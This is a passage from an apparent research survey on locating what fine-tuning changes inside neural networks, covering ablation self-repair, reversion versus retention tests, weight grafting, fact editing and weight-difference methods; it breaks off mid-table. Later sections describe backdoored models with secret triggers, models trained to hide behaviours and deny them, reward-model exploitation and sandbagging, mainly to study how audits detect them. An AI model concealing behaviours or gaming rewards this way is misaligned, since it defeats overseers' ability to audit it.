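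Apart from the GPT-2 test, the evidence comes from one task and one answer position. The researchers also chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for a whole network. The responses follow a straight line only between λ = −1 and λ = 1, the range between a component's natural values on the two statements, and level off beyond it. Mean ablation moved one of the two GPT-2 name movers outside this range on 40% of prompt pairs.

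Even within the range, the line is an approximation. The doses of 0.5 and −0.5 lie between the fitted ones, so predicting them shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. Joining the nearest measured points gave about a quarter of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a component could do nothing in the intact network and switch on after an ablation. They found no such component, but their results don't rule one out elsewhere.

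### Repair varies with model size

In a newer study, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sentences about Mary and John. They removed the heads that retrieve the correct name, then divided the repair across the whole network into three parts: the change in heads that suppress the predicted name, the net change in all other heads and MLP blocks, and the effect of normalisation.

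When the researchers removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the total repair was 0.97 logits. The suppressing heads supplied 0.32 of this by opposing the name less, other components supplied 0.51, and normalisation accounts for the remaining 0.14 or so. The suppressing heads had subtracted only 0.41 in the intact model, so they could contribute little more, and the other components supplied the largest share of the repair as the researchers removed more heads.

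The 0.51 may not reflect only genuine backup, because it is a net figure for hundreds of heads and many MLP blocks, some of which may have been suppressing the name before the ablation. Measuring each component's response at several doses would help to separate backup from reduced suppression.

The amount of repair also depended strongly on the model. The researchers compared six Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, adjusting the number of removed heads so that each model lost 0.5 logits of direct effect. In the smallest model, repair more than offset the loss, and the margin rose by 0.05. In the largest, the margin fell by 0.38.

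One cause is that the small model had more suppression to release. Its suppressing heads subtracted about 1.1 logits when the model was intact, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. So the same ablation could make a head look useless in one model and important in another, even though the removed heads contributed equally in both. Size can't be the only factor, because McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole layers on a different task.

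### What this means for restoring old weights

None of these studies measured self-repair after reverting a fine-tuned component, but Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues tested another kind of weight change. They used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits. The heads' direct effect fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin between the correct name and the repeated one fell by only 0.54. Later components can therefore compensate for altered weights as well as for missing output.

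Later components probably also respond when a component's old weights are restored. Suppose fine-tuning raises a head's direct effect on a logit from 1 to 3, and a later neuron subtracts half of whatever the head adds. Restoring the head's old weights lowers its direct effect by 2, but the neuron then subtracts 1 less, so the logit falls by 1. This is the correct net effect of the update in this network, but only half of the change in the head's direct effect.

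Joint adaptation can cause the opposite error. Suppose the fine-tuned head also adds an unwanted 2 to another token's logit, and a later layer has learned to subtract a constant 2 from that logit. Restoring only the head removes the unwanted 2 but leaves the correction, so the model underrates the token and makes mistakes where it is the right answer. These mistakes count towards the head's reversion score, although they come from a mismatch between old and new weights, not from losing anything useful.

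Restoring one component therefore sends later components different signals from the ones training had adjusted them to. This is also an inference from how the networks work. Self-repair can lower the resulting score and this mismatch can raise it, so we can't tell from the score alone how much either contributed.

Comparing ablations before and after fine-tuning has a related problem, because training can change how strongly the network compensates. Ahmad and colleagues also ran their experiment on the pretrained versions of the same four models. The counterweights they followed responded in those versions too, so instruction tuning hadn't created them. But in Mistral, the counterweights restored 24% to 25% of the lost margin before instruction tuning and 8% to 11% afterwards. In Qwen, they restored 22% to 27% before and 9% to 10% afterwards. Some of these measurements used doses beyond the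 natural range, and the intact margins were much larger after tuning.

If removing a head does more damage after fine-tuning, the head may have become more important, or the rest of the network may be compensating less. A researcher can check by removing the head from each model again while holding the later components at the activity they had with the head intact. If the difference in damage between the models disappears, it came from how the later components responded to the removal rather than from the head's direct effect.

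## Does undoing a component's update show what it contributed?

Reverting a component's update shows how much the fine-tuned network loses without it, but not how much the update achieves on its own. Retention tests that. Liao and colleagues give a formula for each test. For a component C and a measure of performance A, such as accuracy,

necessity(C) = A(fine-tuned) − A(C reverted)

recovery(C) = [A(only C retained) − A(original)] / [A(fine-tuned) − A(original)]

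Suppose training raises accuracy from 40% to 90%, a gain of 50 points. If reverting only component C's update lowers accuracy to 85%, C's necessity is 5 points. If keeping only C's update gives 80% accuracy, C recovers 40 of the 50 points, so its recovery is 80%. Necessity is in points and recovery is a share of the gain, so comparing them requires dividing necessity by the gain too, which gives 10%.

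### Five image classifiers

Liao and colleagues ran both tests on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its vector with vectors for the possible captions. They trained the last six blocks for each task, as in the chart experiment, and kept the caption vectors fixed. Besides the charts, which show 13 financial patterns, they used photographs of flowers and aircraft, and satellite images of land. They repeated the flower task on a smaller version of CLIP.

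In each test they grouped the value and output matrices of all the heads in the six blocks into one component (VO), the query and key matrices into another (QK), and the MLP blocks into a third.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Recovery, VO only | Recovery, MLP only | Points lost, VO reverted | Points lost, MLP reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts | 13.6% | 98.5% | 81% | 99% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
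| Flowers | 78.7% | 99.0% | 55% | 86% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Satellite images | 47.0% | 97.7% | 87% | 96% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.1% | 74.3% | 43% | 68% | 6.1 | 12.7 |
| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 69.7% | 97.4% | 44% | 81% | 3.0 | 12.4 |

On the charts, reverting the VO updates did not lower accuracy, but applying only those updates to the original model raised its accuracy from 13.6% to 82.2%. The reversion test alone could therefore wrongly suggest that training these matrices had no useful effect. The two tests' estimates of the VO updates' contribution differ by about 69 points, which is the interaction between the VO updates and all the others. A Shapley division of credit would average the two estimates and assign VO about 34 points, a figure that neither experiment produces.

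On aircraft, reverting either component did reduce accuracy. Reverting VO lost 14% of the 43-point gain and reverting the MLP blocks lost 29%, still well below their respective recoveries of 43% and 68%.

Liao and colleagues use the term "operational redundancy" when two components each recover a substantial part of the gain and reverting either one lowers accuracy by at most five points. The results on charts, on satellite images and on flowers with the larger model meet this test. But a fixed five-point limit is loose when the gain is small. Training raised the larger model's accuracy on flowers by only 20 points, so the 5 points lost by reverting the MLP updates were about a quarter of the gain.

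### Redundancy or a ceiling?

High recovery and low necessity can occur together even when two updates do separate work, because an image that is already classified correctly can't become more correct. The margin of an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the model classifies the image correctly when the margin is positive. Suppose an image has a margin of −2 before training. The VO update adds 3 and the MLP update adds 5, and neither amount depends on whether the other update is present.

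| Updates in place | Margin | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −2 | No |
| VO only | 1 | Yes |
| MLP only | 3 | Yes |
| Both | 6 | Yes |

Either update alone recovers the whole gain in accuracy on this image, and reverting just one of them leaves accuracy unchanged. But the VO update recovers 3/8 of the gain in margin and the MLP update recovers the other 5/8, with no overlap.

On the charts, too, reverting the VO updates left accuracy at 98.5%, but the mean margin fell from 7.576 to 6.057. The margin also fell in the other four settings, by between 1.0 and 2.9. On the charts, the VO updates recovered 81% of the gain in accuracy but only 28% of the gain in margin.

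Adding up the recoveries of VO, QK and the MLP blocks shows how much of the overlap depends on the measure. If the three components contributed separately and nothing else mattered, the recoveries would total 100%.

| Task | Total recovery, accuracy | Total recovery, margin |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 213% | 112% |
| Flowers | 161% | 96% |
| Satellite images | 218% | 93% |
| Aircraft | 130% | 84% |
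| Flowers, smaller CLIP | 138% | 96% |

Measured by accuracy, the components seem to do the same work more than twice over on two of the tasks. Measured by margin, the totals are close to what separate contributions would give. Much of the apparent redundancy therefore comes from using accuracy, which counts correct answers but doesn't measure how secure they are. Aircraft has the smallest excess in accuracy, as expected, because the fine-tuned model was furthest from a perfect score on that task.

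The margin doesn't fully answer the question. It is averaged over images, so overlap on some could cancel out cooperation on others. It also gives a larger margin on an easy image as much weight as a correction on a hard one.

Liao and colleagues point out that the contrast also appears in the cross-entropy loss, which depends on the model's probabilities rather than a count of right answers. On the charts and satellite images, reverting VO had an effect on the loss indistinguishable from zero, while retaining VO alone recovered 75% and 82% of the improvement. But the loss also has a limit, since it can't fall below zero. With two classes, an image with margin m has a loss of log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is about 0.0005 at a margin of 7.6 and 0.002 at 6.1. A fall in margin therefore barely changes the loss on images that the model classifies confidently.

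The right measure depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to remove a skill needs to know that the model can still classify charts without the VO updates, whatever the reason. The margin is more useful for learning what training put into those matrices.

### Random subsets and shared corrections

A recovery of 50% or 80% also needs a baseline, since almost any large part of the update might recover as much. In each layer, the value and output matrices hold one sixth of the attention and MLP weights. Liao and colleagues therefore kept a random sixth of the weight changes in each layer, undid the rest, and repeated this with ten different selections.

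On average, the random selections recovered 55% of the improvement in loss on the charts and 28% on aircraft. The VO weights recovered 75% and 50%, and they beat all ten random selections in every setting. So the VO updates hold more than a random share of the improvement, but their advantage over random weights is much smaller than their recovery alone suggests. The comparison matches the number of weights but not the size of their changes, and a difference in size could explain part of the advantage.

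The researchers also checked whether VO and the MLP blocks correct the same mistakes. The original model misclassified 674 of the 780 test charts, and the VO updates alone and the MLP updates alone both corrected the same 532 of these, or 79%. This is weak evidence of duplication, because the MLP updates alone corrected at least 653, which made a large overlap inevitable. If the two sets of corrections had been independent, the overlap would still have been about 77%.

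On aircraft, the overlap was smaller but more informative. Both components corrected the same 25% of the original errors, compared with about 14% expected if their corrections had been independent. This excess may not mean that they learned the same thing, because some images are easier than others and any improvement to the model would tend to correct those first.

A narrower experiment shows how much the rest of the network matters. On the charts, Liao and colleagues picked out 56 directions in the VO updates that matched descriptions of financial patterns. Removing them from the fully fine-tuned model lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. In the model that kept only the VO updates, a similar procedure reduced recovery by 37 percentage points more than removing random directions did. The procedure also deletes whatever the original model wrote along these directions, so it does more than undo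 the update.

### A failed prediction and a sequence of tests

The researchers originally expected the MLP updates to account for most of the new skill and the VO updates to contribute little. They predicted that, on at least two of the standard datasets, reverting VO would lower performance by at most 5 points, retaining VO alone would recover at most 25% of the gain, and retaining the MLP updates alone would recover at least 50%. The prediction failed because retaining VO alone recovered at least 43% of the gain in every setting. The reversion results alone would have seemed to support the prediction, since the loss from reverting VO stayed within 5 points everywhere except on aircraft.

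The measurements of loss and margin and the random selections were added after the accuracy results were known, so they are follow-up analyses, not tests of predictions made in advance. All the evidence comes from one kind of model and one training recipe, with the first part of the network frozen.

From this experience, they recommend a sequence of tests:

1. State exactly which weights and biases each edit changes.
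2. Test the original and fine-tuned models on the same examples, and pair every reversion with a clearly defined retention.
3. Report raw performance and recovery, and include a continuous measure such as loss or margin.
4. Compare the retained component with random subsets of the same size.
5. Count how many of the original model's errors different components correct in common.

The first step matters because reverting and retaining a component may not be exact opposites, even when both edits use the same name for it. In their own experiments, the output matrix kept its fine-tuned bias both when VO was reverted and when it was retained. The effect seems small, since restoring all the biases in the retention test on charts only changed accuracy from 82.2% to 81.9%.

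### Freezing a component during training

Reversion and retention both alter a finished network. Freezing a component during training instead gives the other components a chance to learn while it stays fixed. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) uses this method on a French model that learns by filling in missing words. Temporarily switching to next-word prediction during further training on biomedical text raised the model's average score on eight tasks to 61.6%, compared with 58.9% without the switch.

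Freezing the lowest eight of the 22 layers during the switch eliminated the advantage, but freezing the next seven instead did not. The low layers therefore had to be free to change for the method to work. But transplanting low layers after training hurt performance, so layers that have to change during training may still be useless when moved into another network.

Training can succeed without changing the middle layers, but reverting them after an ordinary run could still do damage.

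### Where does a model retrieve a new fact?

The experiments described so far swap a component's weights for the whole input. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) also choose which token positions the swap applies to, to study when a language model retrieves a fact it has just learned.

They fine-tuned four models with between 1.2 and 2.8 billion parameters on short texts about invented films, each co-starring two real actors. They gave the models prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with" and counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the five most likely next tokens. The model might retrieve the co-star while processing the first actor's name and carry the information forward, or it might retrieve the co-star at the final token, just before answering.

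Activation patching can't easily separate these possibilities. Suppose a researcher copies the fine-tuned model's residual stream at the final token in layer 20 into the original model, and the original model then produces the right name. Layer 20 may have looked up the name, an earlier layer may have done so, or attention may have brought the name from an earlier token. The copied activity includes everything computed up to that point, so the result is the same in all three cases. Patching in the opposite direction has the same problem, because it erases information that arrived from elsewhere along with anything layer 20 added.

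Dynamic weight grafting leaves the activity alone and changes the weights that act on it. The procedure handles one token at a time:

1. Choose which weight matrices should be fine-tuned at this position.
2. Put those matrices into the original model and process the token.
3. Save the resulting keys and values, so that later tokens can attend to them.
4. Restore the original weights and move on to the next token.

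A grafted component therefore works on whatever the rest of this hybrid model has computed. If the right answer appears only when a component has its fine-tuned weights, the update contributed something that wasn't already in the component's input.

### Two routes to the answer

Nief and colleagues first grafted all the fine-tuned weights at selected positions. Using them only at the first actor's name and the final token restored nearly the full performance of the fine-tuned model. With them everywhere except those two positions, the model gave almost no correct answers. Retention and reversion agree here. The two positions together are sufficient, and at least one of them is necessary in the fine-tuned model.

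Whether one route was enough for good performance depended on the model and the sentence form. In some cases, it was enough to use the fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name. In others, it was enough to use them only at the final token, even though the original model had processed the name and contained no information about the new film. Some cases required both.

Only GPT-2 XL still did well when the researchers used fine-tuned weights everywhere except at the final token. The other three models scored close to zero, so on this prompt they needed the fine-tuned weights at the final token and did not have two interchangeable copies of the fact. The route through the final token was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in the two older models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Nief and colleagues suggest this is because newer models have more expressive attention, but the models also differ in their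 training data and many design details.

The final token of the test sentence is also the word "with", which itself signals that a co-star comes next. To check whether the position or the word mattered, the researchers used a question that ends with "An actor named". The models again retrieved the answer at the final token.

They then looked for the components responsible at that token, using a known weakness of language models called the "reversal curse". A model trained only on sentences saying that actor A starred with actor B often can't answer when asked who B starred with. They could therefore train one model to learn the form of the task but not the reversed facts, and another to learn both. They transferred components from the second model to the first.

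In Gemma and Llama, transferring the attention output matrices and the MLP blocks at the final token worked nearly as well as transferring all of attention and the MLP blocks. The queries, keys and values had to come from a model that had learned the task, but not necessarily these particular facts. A hybrid built on the original model instead needed task-trained attention both at the first actor's name and at the final token.

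This is more specific than a single score for each layer, but the result depends on the experimental conditions. Each route alone was weaker with gentler fine-tuning, and also when Gemma learned from Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films. In the film experiment, the two places together still came close to full performance. The hybrids also sometimes gave most of the probability to common words such as "the". Nief and colleagues suspect that mixing old and new components makes the model's predictions uncertain. If so, some failures are caused by the mixing and not by a lack of information. There are also far too many combinations of positions and components to test them all.

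### Very small grafts

The idea of moving fine-tuned weights into the original network is older. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, looked for the smallest set of weights that would carry a new skill. They wrote the grafted network as

θ(grafted) = θ(original) + γ ⊙ [θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original)]

θ stands for all the weights, γ is a list with a 1 for each weight that keeps its update and a 0 for each that loses it, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The list started with 1s for the weights that had moved furthest, and gradient descent then adjusted it to lower the grafted network's error on the task.

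For RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, fewer than 8,500 weights (about one in 10,000) were enough to keep more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Choosing the same number of weights only by how far they had moved worked much worse.

The 95% is a share of accuracy, not of the improvement. On one task with two possible answers, the graft scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, so the graft kept 96% of the accuracy but only about 91% of the improvement over guessing. When Panigrahi and colleagues later compared skills in a model trained on eight tasks, they used a measure with the same form as recovery.

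Finding such a small set doesn't show that the other updates were useless. The researchers tested whether the selected weights were sufficient but didn't report what happens when the fine-tuned network loses only those weights. The search is also a form of training, because it uses examples of the task to choose among millions of available changes. Other small sets might do equally well.

The result depends on the optimizer too. Models trained with stochastic gradient descent had good small grafts, but models trained on a single task with AdamW did not, unless training included a penalty for moving the weights. An ordinary fine-tuned language model therefore may not have its new skill in a few thousand weights.

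In another comparison in the paper, training only RoBERTa's biases, with all other weights frozen, worked about as well as training the whole network. But when all the weights had been trained together, transferring only the biases restored little of the skill. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore relies mostly on other weights, even though biases can learn these tasks when trained alone.

### Locating a fact and choosing where to edit

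Researchers have often assumed that the best place to change a fact is where the network stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J already got right.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. The method adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activity of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They edited the facts mainly with ROME, which changes one MLP matrix to make the model give a chosen false answer.

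A layer's tracing effect was a poor guide to how well editing that layer worked. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the researchers reached the same conclusion with other measures, including whether an edit carried over to rephrased sentences and whether it left similar facts unchanged. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts. In the most favourable case, which copied the noisy input of causal tracing, the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variation.

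Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer may override information from other layers. A successful edit therefore shows that a component can control the answer, but not that the answer originally came from that component.

Later experiments mostly support this distinction. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) studied 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, chosen because probes on them could detect whether an answer was truthful. Adding a simple vector to these heads made the model more truthful, while adding one to random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the 16 heads were special.

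The difference disappeared when the researchers used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets then often worked as well as the chosen one, and both nearly matched the result of training the output matrices in every layer. The researchers also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of them were each enough to produce the same result. The first comparison had shown which heads responded to one simple edit, not which heads could control the behaviour.

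Fine-tuning gives similar results. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, trained one part of a model at a time to learn 1,000 new answers. They tried 160 locations in LLaMA3-8B, and training nearly any of them taught the model the new answers almost perfectly. But training early layers worked best for rephrased questions, while training later layers did less damage to the model's general abilities.

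Causal tracing can sometimes help in choosing a layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Park and Jo (2026), finds that the layers with the strongest tracing effects overlap with the best layers to edit, but don't match them exactly. According to *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), choosing layers by causal mediation works better than choosing at random, and a method based on gradients works better still. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process speech, layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. These papers compare layers or positions on average, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact helps predict how well editing that fact will work.

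### Does it help to train the components that matter?

The editing studies start from facts that a model learned in pretraining. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) asked the same question about fine-tuning. Asiaee first located what a fine-tuned model had gained, then trained only the parts of the original model that seemed to matter.

Asiaee fine-tuned the language model Pythia-410M separately on mathematics problems, general multiple-choice questions and biomedical questions. Asiaee then inserted the fine-tuned activity of each attention head and MLP block into the original model and ranked these components by how much this improved the probability of the reference answer. Inserting the top five of the 408 components together recovered 93% of the improvement on the multiple-choice questions and 103% on the biomedical ones, but only 34% on mathematics.

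The two high figures need qualification because the score included the marker that ends an answer. Learning to predict this marker accounted for 89% of the improvement on the multiple-choice questions and about 60% on the biomedical ones. The fine-tuned biomedical model also answered "yes" to 99.7% of the test questions. The five components may therefore carry mostly the answer format and a preference for "yes", with little biomedical knowledge.

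Asiaee then trained LoRA adapters in a limited number of layers, keeping the number of trainable parameters the same. On mathematics, layers chosen from the ranking gave a loss of 1.310, slightly worse than the 1.278 for layers chosen at random. On the other two tasks, the layers chosen from the ranking did slightly better, but the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The test may understate the value of the ranking, because Asiaee chose the layers by their attention heads even though MLP blocks were among the highest-ranked components.

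Adding up single-component scores can also count the same gain twice. Suppose a changed signal leaves one component and reaches the output only through a second one. Inserting the fine-tuned activity of either component then produces the whole gain, so both scores include it. Asiaee therefore uses single-component scores only to find candidates, and measures the effect of each selected group directly.

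## Does reading the whole change at once avoid the problem?

Some methods describe what fine-tuning taught a network without attributing it to individual components. They can often identify a new behaviour, even one that the model has learned to hide. But correctly identifying a behaviour usually reveals little about which weights produce it.

### The strongest directions of each delta

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into simple pieces, each of which measures the input along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another. The reading directions are perpendicular to each other, as are the writing directions, and the singular values give the strength of each piece:

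ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is a reading direction, u is a writing direction, and σ₁ is the largest singular value.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to detect unusual inputs without access to the training data. In every layer, they took the 20 strongest writing directions from the delta of the attention output matrix and 20 from the delta of the MLP output matrix. They then ran the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and recorded the range of how closely its activity lined up with each direction. They flagged any later input that fell outside the range for at least one direction.

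The researchers tested this on nine kinds of backdoored model, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations with a trigger. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, which they attribute to trigger words ("2024" and "OpenAI") that were also common in the ordinary conversations. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%. For models trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36% and 95% of conversations about it.

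Part of the single-component problem returns because the method decomposes each matrix separately. In one backdoored model, the twelfth-strongest direction in layer 4's attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. But activity along that direction can come from any earlier component, so this separation doesn't show that the backdoor is in layer 4.

The ranking of directions also depends on how the weights are scaled, even when the scaling doesn't change what the networks compute. For example, if one head's output matrix is multiplied by a large constant and its value matrix is divided by the same constant in both networks, that head's part of the output matrix's delta grows, and its directions can push those of other heads out of the top 20.

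### Keeping only one direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* keeps only the strongest piece of the change to each matrix. Its models come from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. The models learned their behaviour either from documents that describe it or from conversations that demonstrate it, and they also learned not to admit it.

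*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, an online account of the method, describes how the researchers added the truncated deltas to the original model and asked it 15 questions that invited it to confess to unusual habits. An AI agent read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases for the models trained on documents, but in only 18% to 38% for those trained on conversations.

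The proposed explanation is that the strongest direction carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones carry the training not to confess. In the adapter examined most closely, most of the deltas had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction held at least half of the squared norm. But Altaf's noise baselines showed that a low stable rank doesn't show what an update taught. The explanation is unverified, according to the online account. A direct test would be to remove the strongest direction, keep the rest, and check whether the behaviour disappears.

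The gap between the two groups may also have a simpler cause. Documents describe the behaviour explicitly, which makes it easier for a model to report. Before they were trained not to confess, the models trained on documents reported their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the others. Truncation may mainly undo that later training, which would help only if the model could already describe its behaviour.

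The method was less successful with a model trained to exploit 52 biases of a reward model, a system that scores answers during training. With one direction per matrix, the agent identified none of the biases. With two or three directions, it identified three in ten guesses. All these experiments used LoRA. They also truncated every matrix at once, so even a perfect score wouldn't show which matrices mattered.

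### Training a model to describe its own delta

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to put their deltas into words. They call the method Diff Interpretation Tuning. It has three steps:

1. Fine-tune many copies of one model, each on a different known subject.
2. Attach the same LoRA adapter to all the copies and train only the adapter, so that each copy correctly answers a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"
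3. Attach the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask it the same question.

In the main test, they made 4,760 deltas, each of which taught the model to bring up a particular topic when a message began with a secret code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A second adapter learned to give the headline behind a set of invented news stories. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

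| Adapter | Average score on hidden topics | Average score on news headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news stories | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None (direct question) | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each adapter worked very well on its own kind of delta and was almost useless on the other. The topic adapter also worked on a different kind of trigger, an invisible character, with a score of 4.66. But when Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, the adapters got 0 out of 100 right in each of five models, so a model can report a hidden behaviour without being able to report what triggers it.

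The adapter changes nearly every weight matrix and outputs only a sentence, so it doesn't show where in the network the learned change is located. Goel and colleagues also leave open whether it relies on the weights or on the activity they produce. Because the adapter adds fixed updates to matrices such as V and O, it may fail if someone rewrites the fine-tuned network in different internal coordinates, even if the network still computes the same function.

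Later work partly solved the problem of generalising to new settings. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, much more varied training behaviours and a final stage of preference training to discourage false reports. An AI agent using the adapter identified the hidden behaviour in AuditBench models 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, even though the adapter had never been trained on models like these.

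The reports are still incomplete and sometimes wrong. For the model with 52 reward-model biases, they identified 16 of the biases but never mentioned the underlying goal of scoring well with the reward model. With the adapter, AuditBench models that had other hidden behaviours also described sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 15.8% of responses.

These adapters learned from behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) instead trained adapters to report changes in safety, including unintended ones, across 213 publicly available fine-tuned models. The adapters could also judge unfamiliar models and categories of harm. Activation patching showed that the verdict of "safer" or "riskier" depended mostly on what the original weights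 computed in late MLP blocks. This result shows where the model forms its report, but not which updates made it safer or riskier.

### Differences in activity on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can affect a model's activity even when it reads about something else. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models from before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

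δⱼ = average of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the residual streams at position j in the middle layer, before and after fine-tuning.

They interpreted this difference in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt designed to make the model name the word the difference most resembles, and they added a scaled copy of it to the stream while the fine-tuned model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the first method produced words such as "Culinary". Under the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about baking cakes.

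The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that saw these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject or kind of training for 91% of them. An agent that had 50 prompts but not the results did so for 39%.

To test whether the difference affected the model's predictions, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned stream's value along this direction with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents became worse in all three models tested, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them. The researchers suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by always representing baking, whatever the text.

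Experiments that mixed in unrelated data support this explanation. Adding one sample of web text for every ten fine-tuning samples made the traces much weaker. When the amounts were equal, the agent's average score no longer rose above the level for identifying the general topic. The models also absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may explain part of the drop. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. A clear difference is therefore good evidence of narrow training, but the lack of one doesn't show that the model learned nothing new.

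The method also can't locate the update. The researchers chose the middle layer in advance because they expected it to contain the most information. The difference at that layer combines the changes in all earlier layers' outputs. If layer 3 starts adding a "baking" vector and the next ten layers leave it alone, the same difference will appear at all ten.

### A shared dictionary for two models

Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, break activity down into more specific parts. They build on sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activity vector as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. A crosscoder describes both models with the same features:

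a ≈ Dz

b ≈ D′z

Here a is the original model's activity and b is the fine-tuned model's. The vector z contains the strength of each feature, and D and D′ contain the features' directions in the two models. If a feature's direction has a length near zero in D but a substantial length in D′, the feature appears to be new. If the lengths are similar, both models use the feature.

This comparison can make features look new when both models have them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined crosscoders with 73,728 features, trained on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard design penalises the total strength of the active features so that few are active at once. This penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the model where it matters slightly less, even though both models use it. It can also split a shared feature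 into two, one for each model. Limiting the number of active features, instead of penalising their strength, largely avoids both errors.

That solution leaves the opposite problem of missing small, rare changes. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models' activity, so it tends to take one of the limited feature slots from a feature that captures only such a change. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) likewise suggests that crosscoders may be too indirect for finding backdoors, where the change itself is what matters.

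Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the training loss that rewards predicting the difference between the models:

L = ‖(b − a) − (D′ − D)z*‖²

Here z* is z with the shared features set to zero. The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features, and only the other 80% can explain the difference. They also train on both models' answers to the same kinds of prompts to make small differences easier to detect.

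The Delta-Crosscoder was tested on ten narrowly fine-tuned models. For each model, the researchers took the three features that looked most specific to fine-tuning, then checked which texts activated those features and what happened when they added or subtracted them. The Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models, compared with six for an earlier variant and no more than five for standard crosscoders. No feature stood out in a comparison of two identical copies of a Llama model, so the method doesn't seem to produce false differences.

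The results were weaker for a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Adding or subtracting its feature had little consistent effect unless the prompt was about favourite animals. The simpler activation-difference method scored higher on this model and about the same on the others. By default, the crosscoder's training also included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but the researchers report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

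Adding a feature to the original model often produced the new behaviour. With the baking feature added, for example, the original model agreed with the false claim that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F. This shows that the original model's later layers can already turn the feature into the behaviour. But the crosscoder reads only one layer, so it doesn't show which weights produce the feature in the fine-tuned model.

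### A proposed standard for explaining a change

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation should be about the change itself. Explaining only the fine-tuned model can't show what was already there before fine-tuning, and comparing separate explanations of the two models doesn't show that a difference between them caused the new behaviour. They propose ten criteria and apply most of them to a small Qwen model they trained to give harmful medical advice.

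| Criterion | What it requires | In the worked example |
|---|---|---|
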